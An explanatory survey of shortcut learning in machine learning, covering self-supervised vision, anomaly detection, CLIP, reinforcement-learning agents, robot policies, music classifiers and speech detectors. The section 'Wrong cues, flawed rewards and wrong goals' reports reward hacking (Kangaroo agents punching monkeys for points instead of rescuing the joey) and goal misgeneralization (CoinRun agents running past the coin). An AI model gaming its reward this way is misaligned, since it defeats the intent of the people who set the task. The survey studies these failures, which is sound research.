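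The network also used another cue, which the researchers had not expected. A camera lens focuses different colours slightly differently, so in some cameras the green part of the image is a little smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves faint green and magenta fringes that vary with a patch's position in the frame. A network that can locate both patches in the frame can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them. The researchers noticed the problem when they searched for patches with similar representations and found that some matches shared only a location.

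To check, they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Choosing the best tenth exaggerates that difference, but suppressing the fringes raised the error on the best tenth to 0.321, which is better evidence that the network had used them.

They tried two fixes. One removed the green-magenta part of every pixel's colour, so that a greenish pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 160 and 100 became a grey one with 120 of each. The other replaced two of the three colour channels in each patch with noise. Networks pretrained with these fixes reached a mean average precision of 45.7 and 46.3 at finding objects in PASCAL VOC pictures, compared with 39.8 for the same design without pretraining. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017)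 later blurred the colours but kept the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes and preserves more of the colour.

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each photograph into nine tiles, shuffled them into one of a fixed set of orders, and trained a network to name the order. People solve jigsaws partly by matching edges and colours, and so can a network. The researchers left random gaps between the tiles, adjusted every tile to the same average brightness and contrast, and shifted the colour channels slightly to disguise the lens fringes. They then left out one fix at a time:

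| Fixes used | Puzzles solved | Object detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 52.6 |
| No gaps | 98% | 47.7 |
| No brightness and contrast adjustment | 90% | 43.5 |
| No colour shifting | 89% | 51.1 |

Each omission made the network better at jigsaws and worse at detecting objects, but the gain in puzzle score was a poor predictor of the loss in detection. Leaving out the brightness adjustment raised the puzzle score by only two points but harmed detection the most.

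A harder puzzle does not always improve detection, however. Increasing the number of possible orders from 10 to 1,000 lowered the puzzle score from 97% to 71% and raised detection from 49.2 to 53.2. But when Noroozi and Favaro kept 1,000 orders and made them more alike, the puzzle score fell to 54% and detection fell to 50.2. If two orders differ only in where they put two tiles of blue sky, nobody can tell which is right, so the network learns nothing from choosing between them.

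### Which way a video runs

Video offers another free label, the direction of play, because a program can reverse any clip. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell forward clips from reversed ones using the motion between frames. They hoped it would learn regularities such as water flowing downwards. On UCF101, a collection of clips of human actions, the network was right 98% of the time.

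About 46% of those clips had black borders. Compression had left faint variations in the borders, which changed differently over time when the clip ran backwards. Accuracy fell to 90% when the researchers made the borders completely black. They then grouped the clips that the network classified most confidently and found that in some groups the camera always tilted down or zoomed in. On clips that they could stabilise, removing the camera's motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

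The researchers also suspected that video compression could reveal which way a video was playing, because it often predicts each frame from earlier ones. To test this, they collected videos that had not been compressed this way, then compressed copies of them forwards and backwards. Accuracy was between 58% and 59% whichever version they used for training and testing, so compression was not revealing the direction. After the researchers cleaned two larger collections, people and the final network did about equally well. Both scored 81% on one collection, while on the other people scored 83% and the network 79%.

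Camera motion provides little information about how the world moves, so it is a poor basis for a representation of human actions. But Wei and colleagues also used their network to find shots in Hollywood films that filmmakers had reversed as a special effect, and a habit of camera operators is legitimate evidence for that task.

### Matching two views of one picture

*Contrastive learning* replaces puzzles with a matching task. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that makes two altered copies, or views, of every picture in a batch. In a batch of 4,096 pictures, the network has to match each of the 8,192 views to its partner among the other 8,191. Training moves the representations of partners closer together and those of non-partners further apart.

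Two crops of a beach photo will both be mostly blue and yellow if cropping is the only alteration. Chen and colleagues found that a count of how often each pixel intensity occurs is enough to tell pictures apart, and conjectured that networks use this as a shortcut. They therefore also changed the colours of each crop at random. When they raised the strength of these changes from an eighth of the standard setting to the full setting, the downstream accuracy on ImageNet of the network trained without labels rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same increase lowered the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. This fits the conjecture, since colour helps a network identify objects such as lemons, but also lets it match two crops without identifying what they show. However, the experiment does not show directly what the network was using.

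Another shortcut came from splitting the work across processors. Networks like this one standardise their internal values using averages over a batch of pictures, and each processor normally averages over only its own share. Both views of a picture went to the same processor, so the averages carried information about which views belonged together. The researchers instead computed the averages across all processors.

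In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) asked why such a network would ignore shape if it could use both shape and colour. They define a network as *suppressing* a feature when the distribution of its representations is the same for every value of that feature. They prove that, for idealised features that each vary enough to separate the pictures, a network can reach the lowest possible training error whether it suppresses a given feature or distinguishes it. Better training therefore does not guarantee that the network will recover the missing feature.

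In one experiment, 33 networks were trained on artificial pictures that each had one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. The networks with lower training error tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Making the matching task harder, by giving more weight to pictures that the network represented as similar, improved shape and texture but worsened colour. A possible reason, based on a second proof, is that when all the pictures in a comparison are red, colour cannot help to match them, so the best network for that comparison ignores it.

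Their remedy makes each match look less certain than it is. It subtracts a small amount from the similarity between partners, adds the same amount to the similarity between non-partners, and trains on the average of the ordinary and altered errors. Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to the only other candidate. With a common form of the error and a scaling constant of 0.1, the error is ln(1 + e^(−4)), or 0.018, which leaves the network little to learn from this example. Altering both similarities by 0.1 raises the error to ln(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.127, so a network that already matches by colour can still reduce its error by using shape as well. On the artificial pictures, this improved the learning of colour, shape and texture together. The gains on real pictures were smaller. For example, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

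### Training a network to remove shortcuts

All the fixes for patches, jigsaws and videos depended on somebody noticing the cue. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, tried to find cues automatically, on the assumption that whatever makes a pretext task easy is also easy for an opponent to spoil. They placed a second, smaller network, which they called a *lens*, in front of the main one. The lens edits each picture. Its training minimises

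−(error on the pretext task) + *λ* × (squared change to the pixels),

so it makes the task as hard as it can with the smallest possible edits. The main network trains on the edited pictures at the same time, and a larger *λ* keeps the edits smaller.

The researchers first planted a shortcut in the rotation task by drawing a small arrow in each picture. A network trained on these pictures reached a downstream accuracy of 17.8% on ten classes, not far above chance. With the lens it reached 76.8%, compared with 81.8% for pictures without arrows. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the lens raised downstream accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points on four pretext tasks, including rotation, patches and jigsaws. Those tasks already had their hand-made fixes, which left less for the lens to remove.

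The edits also show which cues each task rewards. For rotation, the lens hid watermarks and the heads and feet of animals. For patches, it altered the coloured fringes that had surprised Doersch and colleagues. Unlike a watermark, a dog's head is useful for recognising dogs, and nobody can know in advance which cues a downstream task will need. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined the representations of the edited and original pictures before training the final classifier.

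The lens could replace some of the hand-made fixes. It made up for leaving out random colour removal, and partly for leaving out random shifts of the patches. It could not replace the adjustment of each patch's overall colour, probably because changing every pixel incurs a large penalty. With SimCLR, the lens learned to blur pictures and weaken their colours, much as the method's designers already did by hand. It slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet but raised the average score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5, so the designers' choices may have suited ImageNet better than vision in general.

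### Anomaly detectors

An *anomaly detector* learns only from normal examples, such as photographs of undamaged bottles, and scores how unusual a new example is. Its training data contain no defects, so it cannot learn to associate a cue with them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors still often gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

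They compared three kinds of detector on altered handwritten digits and on photographs of 15 types of product and material, in which people had marked the defects. From each detector's AUC, as a percentage, they subtracted a measure of how well its heatmap matched the marked defect. One detector had an AUC of 96.4% for toothbrushes, but its heatmaps scored only 20.4%, a difference of 76 points. Another correctly flagged a bottle with a large piece of dirt in the middle, but did so because of fine details around the rim.

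The researchers attribute this to the way the detectors work:

- The first kind measures the distance from a new picture to the normal ones. In pictures with many pixels, this comes close to measuring the distance from the average picture, so the ordinary stripes in a piece of wood outweigh a few small holes.
- An *autoencoder* compresses a picture, rebuilds it and measures the difference. It can fail to rebuild a harmless detail and succeed with the dirt.
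- A deep one-class detector measures distance between internal features, which may have discarded the part of the picture where the defect is.

These explanations are plausible, and a derivation supports the first. The scores are weaker evidence, because a match can also be low when the heatmap is poor or the detector needs only the edge of a defect. A more direct test would be to change the irrelevant detail and check whether the detector's output changes.

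Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Their detector compared each picture's pixels with those of the most similar normal pictures, and its heatmaps suggested that it relied partly on fine grain in the background. They then switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths that grain away. The detector went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%, although the pictures had improved. Blurring every picture first largely solved the problem, with an F1 score of 0.94 before the switch and 0.93 after it.

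They also varied the distance formula while keeping the pictures the same, which tests the claim about structure more directly. Suppose a defect changes 10 pixels by 1 unit each, and harmless grain changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each. If the detector adds up the differences, the defect contributes 10 and the grain 100. If it squares them first, each contributes 10. If it raises them to the fourth power, the defect still contributes 10, but the grain contributes only 0.1. After the switch, F1 fell by 0.19 with plain differences, 0.12 with squares and 0.08 with fourth powers. The formula therefore accounts for much of the weakness.

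### Errors passed to downstream tasks

A flaw in a widely used representation can affect every classifier built on it. The 2024 study examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. Writing in a picture often helps to match it with its caption. Heatmaps for pairs of pictures showed that CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, the score of a CLIP-based classifier for eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Classifiers built on SimCLR and on a network trained with ordinary labels lost less than one point.

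SimCLR's representation of fish pictures, which often include the person who caught the fish, responded more to the people than to the fish. Accuracy at naming 16 kinds of fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% when the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. They suggest that random crops often include the person in the middle of the picture, so SimCLR can match two views using the person alone.

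Their medical example is more alarming but harder to interpret. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical scans, to build a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It scored 88.6% overall, but on X-rays from the collection that supplied all the COVID cases, it wrongly diagnosed 10 of the 25 patients without the disease (40%). Heatmaps showed that PubMedCLIP matched COVID scans by written marks on the images. However, 2,552 of the 2,720 healthy training scans came from a different collection, so the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart using almost any representation. Because of this, and because 25 patients is a small sample, the truck experiment is better evidence that the representation itself caused the errors.

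Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. The truck classifier then scored 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with added logos. Repairing CLIP itself can help every classifier built on it, so the work doesn't have to be repeated for each new task. But this repair would also harm a classifier that has to read signs.

These repairs still needed a person to examine heatmaps and decide what to remove. The experiments do not cover the large image, video and multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, so they do not show how many manual fixes current pretraining requires. Pretraining may not remove such cues by itself, since Ramos and colleagues found that traces of compression and resizing often survive in a network's representation.

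## Irrelevant visual cues in reinforcement learning agents

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. At each step, it receives an *observation*, such as the picture on a game screen, and uses a decision rule called a *policy* to choose an action, such as jumping. Some actions earn a *reward*, such as points, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Game screens offer many possible shortcuts because much of what they show changes as the player progresses.

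### The timer in Sonic

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the score and timer display in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. An agent that runs a level the same way every time reaches each obstacle at the same moment, so it can use the timer to decide when to jump. Agents that saw only this display still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

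Blacking out the display during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the display probably did some harm. But the gains were only about 10%, and the agents could still use the scrolling background in much the same way.

Song and colleagues call this *observational overfitting*. In their model of it, the agent observes

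*h*(*f*(*s*), *g*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*)),

where *s* is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of the player and the monsters, and *θ* identifies the level. The function *f* displays the state in the same way in every level, *g* displays it differently in each one, and *h* combines the two into one picture. The rules and rewards depend only on *s*. The *generalization gap* is the average reward on the training levels minus the expected reward over all levels from the same source.

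Suppose an agent has to cancel a displacement *s* by applying a push of −*s*. It observes two numbers. The first always equals *s*, and the second equals *s* in level 1 but −*s* in level 2. If the agent trains only on level 1, it can use either number, or their average, and make no errors there. In level 2, the average is zero, so an agent that uses it doesn't push at all, and an agent that uses only the second number pushes the wrong way. An agent that trains on both levels has to use the first number alone.

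Song and colleagues studied a larger linear problem of this kind, with 100 relevant dimensions and 1,000 irrelevant ones. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. They also proved that gradient descent cannot remove the irrelevant part of the policy in a simplified one-step version, so there must be a gap.

Making the policy larger than necessary often helped. Extra layers narrowed the gap in the linear problem, although they did not enable the policy to do anything new. Among three image networks, with 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 parameters, the largest generalized best. In another test, these networks received only the irrelevant part of the observation, so they could succeed only by memorizing each level. The smallest network memorized 30 levels but not 50, the middle one memorized 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorize even 2. These networks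 also differ in design, so size may not be the cause. On CoinRun, a platform game, networks of one design with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored 10 on 100 training levels, and 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new ones.

Larger networks did worse in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, probably because each background in Waterbirds nearly always appears with the same type of bird, so a network can rely on the background and memorize the few exceptions. In Song and colleagues' problems, the irrelevant features mean something different in each level, so a network that relied on them would have to memorize every level.

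### Correlations that the agent creates

The training levels correspond to the training sample in supervised learning, so observational overfitting is ordinary overfitting to a sample of levels instead of images. Unlike a classifier's fixed set of images, however, an agent's training data depend on its actions.

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show how an agent's own behaviour can create a spurious correlation, an effect they call *policy confounding*. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of that colour at the far end. Once it has learned the quickest routes, it always takes the upper one after green and the lower one after purple. Its location then reveals the colour, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that made agents slide from one route to the other, agents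 trained with the PPO algorithm could no longer choose the right goal.

PPO learns only from what the current policy does, while another method, DQN, also learns from stored experience, including steps from early in training when the agent wandered more. DQN agents handled the ice when they stored 100,000 steps, but did worse when they stored only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the failure in this maze, though random actions were not enough in another maze where the agent had to fetch a key. Inspecting the maze beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the correlation appeared only as the agents became good at the task. Similarly, the Sonic timer indicates the agent's position only if the agent always runs the level at the same pace.

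### Pong without the opponent

Pong is a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree, based on quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects. The tree for Pong compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996.

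Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it still played. Both their agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible and an agent that watched it should have played as well as before. Heatmaps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible. When the researchers removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained their agents, the agents could play both versions.

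Several of the same researchers later tested many more Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). They changed the games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. On a scale from −21 to 21, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. A third method, IMPALA, was weaker at the original game but apparently relied less on the opponent, since its score fell only from 9 to 6. In a boxing game, changing the colour of the agent's boxer reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1.

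After people had practised for 10 to 15 minutes, their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games and lower in the other two, one of which was *Ms. Pac-Man* with a new maze. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is well supported for Pong, where they changed a known cue. It is less certain for the other games, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar picture without having relied on a particular cue. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped with new colours, but still did badly on most changes to how a game worked. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games so that researchers can edit their code directly, which should make it easier to test one cue at a time.

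### Robots that ignore their instructions

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These models usually learn by imitating recordings of successful movements. The spurious correlations in this data come from how people made the recordings. As *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out, an agent that learns by imitation doesn't help create them.

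Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings that many groups made separately. Each part of the collection has its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, with little overlap between parts. In a simulation, three models trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

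Xing and colleagues measure how strongly viewpoint and task are associated on a scale from 0 to 1. For two parts that share no viewpoints or tasks, the measure equals 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the parts, in bits. If each part has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each part has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, combined independently, *C* is 8 and the measure is 1/3. The viewpoint then identifies which part a recording came from, but not which of that part's four tasks to do.

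They then trained the model π0 on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. With the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time, and its shortcut score, a human rating of the extent to which it did the wrong task, was 0.6. Adding recordings of a third object filmed from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and cut the shortcut score to 0. More variety does not always help. In a simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but giving each task its own viewpoint reduced another model's success to zero.

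A derivation in *APT* (2026) helps explain why ordinary training allows a policy to ignore its instruction. If the scene leaves at most *ε* of uncertainty about the instruction, such a policy can come within *ε* of the lowest possible training error.

Robots trained on the same data can rely on different cues. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0 and its successor π0.5 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, rather than the one they were given, in 99% and 100% of runs. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the task it was given in only 10% of runs. With an earlier version of its pretrained vision-language model, SmolVLA followed the viewpoint in 45% of runs on average.

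Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, *task scrubbing*, trains a classifier to identify the task from the image features, and changes those features during training to make the classifier fail. π0's success with swapped viewpoints rose from 0% to 48%, and it stopped following the viewpoint. The remedy was less reliable for π0.5, which still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time in one of three training runs. On a real robot, where cup colour and background both indicated the task, one model's success rose from 0% to 100%. But the researchers set the strength of the remedy for each model partly by that model's success in swapped conditions. A developer who did not know the cue could not do that, and would probably get worse results.

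Robots can also rely too much on the wording of instructions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that had learned to move down whenever the instruction contained "red", even if the red object was at the top. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) warns that strengthening the influence of language may not help a robot reach the right object, because the instruction may just trigger a familiar movement. Fixing visual shortcuts this way could therefore make language shortcuts worse.

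### Wrong cues, flawed rewards and wrong goals

The Pong agents were rewarded for winning points, which is a suitable goal for a player. However, they relied on the wrong cue to win them, and could no longer play when the opponent disappeared.

In *Kangaroo*, another Atari game, the problem is the reward itself. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. This is reward hacking. The unwanted behaviour earns a high reward even in training, so it doesn't depend on a misleading cue or a change in conditions. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, their agents completed the level.

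*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward remains competent in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end. Other variation in the training levels did not prevent this because the coin's position never changed. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

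Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from a loss of ability. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected penalties. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition, which concerns behaviour and does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

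Goal misgeneralization can also be shortcut learning, since the CoinRun agents relied on location instead of looking for the coin. The line between goal misgeneralization and using a wrong cue is unclear. A Pong agent that keeps its paddle level with a stationary opponent is arguably competently pursuing a different goal, and Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure "goal misalignment". Reward hacking is easier to distinguish from shortcut learning because it needs a different fix. Moving the coin in a few levels helped the CoinRun agents, but rearranging the levels of *Kangaroo* would not help as long as punching monkeys earned more reward than rescuing the joey.

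## Music and speech systems that solve a different problem

The Pong agents that followed their opponent's paddle scored well without tracking the ball. In *The "Horse" Inside*, a paper on music software, Sturm (2016) calls such a system a "horse", after Clever Hans, because it appears to solve a particular problem but does not. The label applies only relative to a stated problem, since a program that cannot recognise rhythms may still be good at measuring tempo.

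### Naming dances by their tempo

Sturm examined a neural network that identified ballroom dances from recordings. The network's data came from BALLROOM, a collection of 698 half-minute excerpts from a ballroom dancing website, each labelled as a cha-cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango or waltz. The researchers who assembled the collection wanted programs to learn the rhythmic patterns typical of each dance. After training on 492 excerpts, the network correctly identified 190 of the other 206.

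He began by working out what the network could detect. A first step compares each ten seconds of sound with copies of itself delayed by up to four seconds, and the network receives only the results. Music that repeats every half second, for example, closely matches a copy delayed by half a second. The comparisons discard nearly all information about pitch and instruments, so the network could not have identified tangos by the bandoneon, even though no other dance in the collection uses one. It had to rely on timing, which includes tempo (the speed of the beat) as well as rhythm (the pattern of long, short and accented notes).

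Tempo is a strong cue in this collection because competition rules prescribe it. A rumba, for example, must have 100 to 108 beats a minute, a tango 124 to 132 and a quickstep 200 to 208. Sturm built a classifier that used only tempo, giving each excerpt the label of the training excerpt with the closest tempo. It named many dances correctly but confused some that had similar tempos. When he doubled the tempo figures for some dances and halved them for others, it did about as well as the network. This second result overstates how well tempo alone works, because nobody can choose between halving and doubling without knowing which dance it is. But it does show that tempo would be nearly enough for a network that also had some hint about how fast to count the beat.

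To test what the network relied on, Sturm changed either the speed or the pitch of the 206 test excerpts in steps of 1%. For each excerpt that the network had classified correctly, he looked for the smallest change that made the network misclassify it. Speed changes of at most about 6% reduced accuracy to 14.3%, the same as guessing among seven dances. Equally small changes to the 16 excerpts it had got wrong raised accuracy to 100%. Shifting the pitch by up to 16% made little difference. He chose each speed change to suit the excerpt, so these figures exaggerate the effect of ordinary variation. But when he applied 32 different changes of up to 15% to every excerpt, waltz was the only dance that the network still classified correctly most of the time.

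He also made 200 recordings with almost no rhythm, each a burst of noise repeating at a steady rate, from 50 to 260 times a minute. The network confidently assigned them to different dances, and the rates it associated with each dance mostly matched that dance's tempo, or half or double it. Stressing every third burst, as in a waltz, did not make "waltz" a clearly more likely answer. With real music, the network labelled every cha-cha in the test set a rumba when it was played at about 96 beats a minute, a tango at about 130 and a samba at about 146.

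In a final experiment, a program generated 6,020 random patterns with the instruments and tempo of a jive and four beats to the bar. The network classified 447 of them with its highest confidence, including 128 as jives and 122 as waltzes, although a waltz has three beats to the bar.

Sturm rejects the objection that tempo really does help to distinguish these dances. He answers that the rules determine which recordings are suitable for a competition, not what makes a piece of music a rumba, and that several excerpts in the collection break them. The collection's makers had also set rhythm as the task, and it would be unfair to change that after seeing the result. He adds that ranking systems by accuracy can favour the horse. Suppose a program recognised the waltz rhythm but had to guess among the other six dances. It would correctly label every waltz and a sixth of the rest, for an average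 accuracy of 2/7, or about 29%, across the seven dances. Researchers would probably discard it and keep the network that used tempo.

In *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, Sturm accepts that a horse may still be completely sufficient for a particular application. An example might be a program that only had to sort music for competitions, where tempos follow the rules.

New data from the same source would not have exposed the problem. In *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, Sturm and Flexer trained seven simpler models on BALLROOM, with accuracies between 66% and 72%. Changing the speed of the test excerpts by up to 15% reduced all seven to about chance. Yet they scored between 62% and 68% on 3,484 recordings downloaded from the same website more than a decade after the first set, presumably because competition music still had the same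 tempos.

### The GTZAN genre benchmark

In the decade after 2002, researchers testing programs that recognise musical genres used GTZAN more often than any other public dataset. It contains 1,000 excerpts in ten genres, including blues, disco and metal. Sturm (2014), in *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, found that about 100 published studies had used it. The best reported accuracy was 61% in 2002, rose until 2009 and then levelled off. Apart from Sturm's own work, only five of the studies gave any sign that someone had listened to the excerpts.

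Some of the excerpts are repeated, mislabelled or distorted. Repeats can cause leakage and wrong labels are label noise, so neither fault is a shortcut in itself. Sturm found that the faults affected some systems differently from others, so they can make comparisons between systems unfair.

Sturm's more basic objection is that, even with a perfect collection, a system can reproduce all the labels without using anything relevant to genre, such as instruments or composition. Sturm and Flexer describe a 2014 test in which Sturm filtered music in ways that listeners could not notice. By choosing the filters, he could lower a genre classifier's accuracy to chance or raise it to 100%. This shows that the classifier depended on something people do not hear, but the test did not identify the cue. A later study found that another genre system used sounds too low for people to hear.

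Sturm also used a genre classifier with 82% accuracy to judge random computer-made compositions, and kept ten that it rated as perfect examples of each genre. Listeners could not recognise any of the genres. This is weaker evidence than the tempo changes, because random compositions differ from anything in the training data, so a classifier that responds to the right features of real music could still misjudge them.

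### Silence in fake speech

Software can imitate a person's voice well enough to deceive listeners, so researchers train detectors to separate genuine recordings from fakes. Many have used data from ASVspoof 2019, a competition for such detectors. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that the genuine recordings in this data had much longer silences before and after the speech than many of the fakes. Text-to-speech programs usually add little silence, partly because developers trim it from the training data.

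The usual measure for these detectors is the *equal error rate*. A detector gives each recording a score and labels it fake if the score is above a chosen threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it labels fake. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. A small network that received only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%.

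As with other partial-input tests, this shows that the cue was available but not that detectors with the whole recording used it. Müller and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of detector on recordings with and without the silences:

| Detector | Silences kept | Silences trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 8.3% | 27.3% |

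Without the silences, all three detectors did worse than the small network did using only the silences' length. When the researchers instead trained an LSTM on full recordings and trimmed only the test set, its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Adding the length of the silence as an input did not improve any of the detectors, probably because they were already extracting it.

Not all of this increase is due to length. Müller and colleagues point out that silence can be legitimate evidence, because a real recording contains faint noise from the room and microphone that a speech generator may not reproduce. Trimming the silence also removes that noise. They object only to the uneven lengths, which a dataset's makers could equalise without removing the silence.

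The 2021 competition included hidden test sets with the silences removed. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reports that the top-ranked detectors did worse on these sets, and that the decline was greater for speech made from text than for one person's voice converted into another's.

Their own study, from November 2026, asks whether a common kind of research finding depends on the silences. Researchers often take a large pretrained speech model and compare its layers to find out which is most useful for detecting fakes. Elabid and Arar trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of one such model, WavLM Base, using all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed data. These are the equal error rates for one version of the classifier on layer 4:

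| Training recordings | Untrimmed test | Trimmed test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Classifiers trained on recordings with silences did much worse on test recordings with the silences trimmed. Their error rose at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 to 4.1 points for classifiers trained on trimmed recordings.

The ranking of the layers partly changed, with 14 of the 66 pairs switching order. Layer 5 remained the best, but layer 1 fell from sixth place to last and layer 2 from fifth to tenth. The length of the opening silence was about equally easy to predict from every layer, so the early layers did not fall because they alone carried the cue. With stricter trimming, layer 6 became the best in three of four comparisons.

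Silence is hard to remove cleanly. If a click comes before a pause, trimming software may stop at the click and leave the pause. After standard trimming, a classifier that used only measurements of the remaining silence still had an error of 33% to 36%. Stricter trimming may cut off quiet speech.

A detector trained on ASVspoof can also learn cues that mislead it on other recordings. In In-the-Wild, a collection of clips of public figures, the fakes had *more* opening silence than the genuine recordings, with a median of 0.24 seconds versus zero. A classifier that had learned the ASVspoof silences did no better than chance there. Trimming both the training and test recordings reduced the layer 4 classifier's error on this collection from 18.3% to 15.1%. However, the collection has only 54 speakers of each kind, and the margin of error for that layer includes zero improvement.

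### Silence in clinical recordings

Some illnesses change how people speak, so researchers have tried to diagnose them from recordings. The Pitt corpus, which is widely used in Alzheimer's research, contains recordings of people describing a picture to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) adapted a pretrained speech model, wav2vec 2.0, to detect the disease from these recordings. The model was right 97.2% of the time on whole recordings and 98.9% of the time on just the silent parts joined together.

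Pauses could be a symptom, but other results point to the recording conditions. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the participants' speech alone, then tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the score from silence, because the model learned the unintended cue even though its training data contained the speech it was supposed to use. The same experiment on a Mandarin collection gave 64.1%.

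Two research competitions had used Pitt corpus recordings with the noise removed and the volume equalised, and accuracy on the silent parts of these was only 56.7% and 61.3%. When Liu and colleagues cleaned the original recordings in a similar way, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% for silence and from 97.2% to 82% for whole recordings. They had selected 168 people with the disease and 99 without, so a model that always predicted Alzheimer's would have been right about 63% of the time. The cleaned silences may therefore have contained nothing useful for detecting the disease. The researchers attribute the original result to background noise and other features of the recording environment, but did not establish which feature was responsible.

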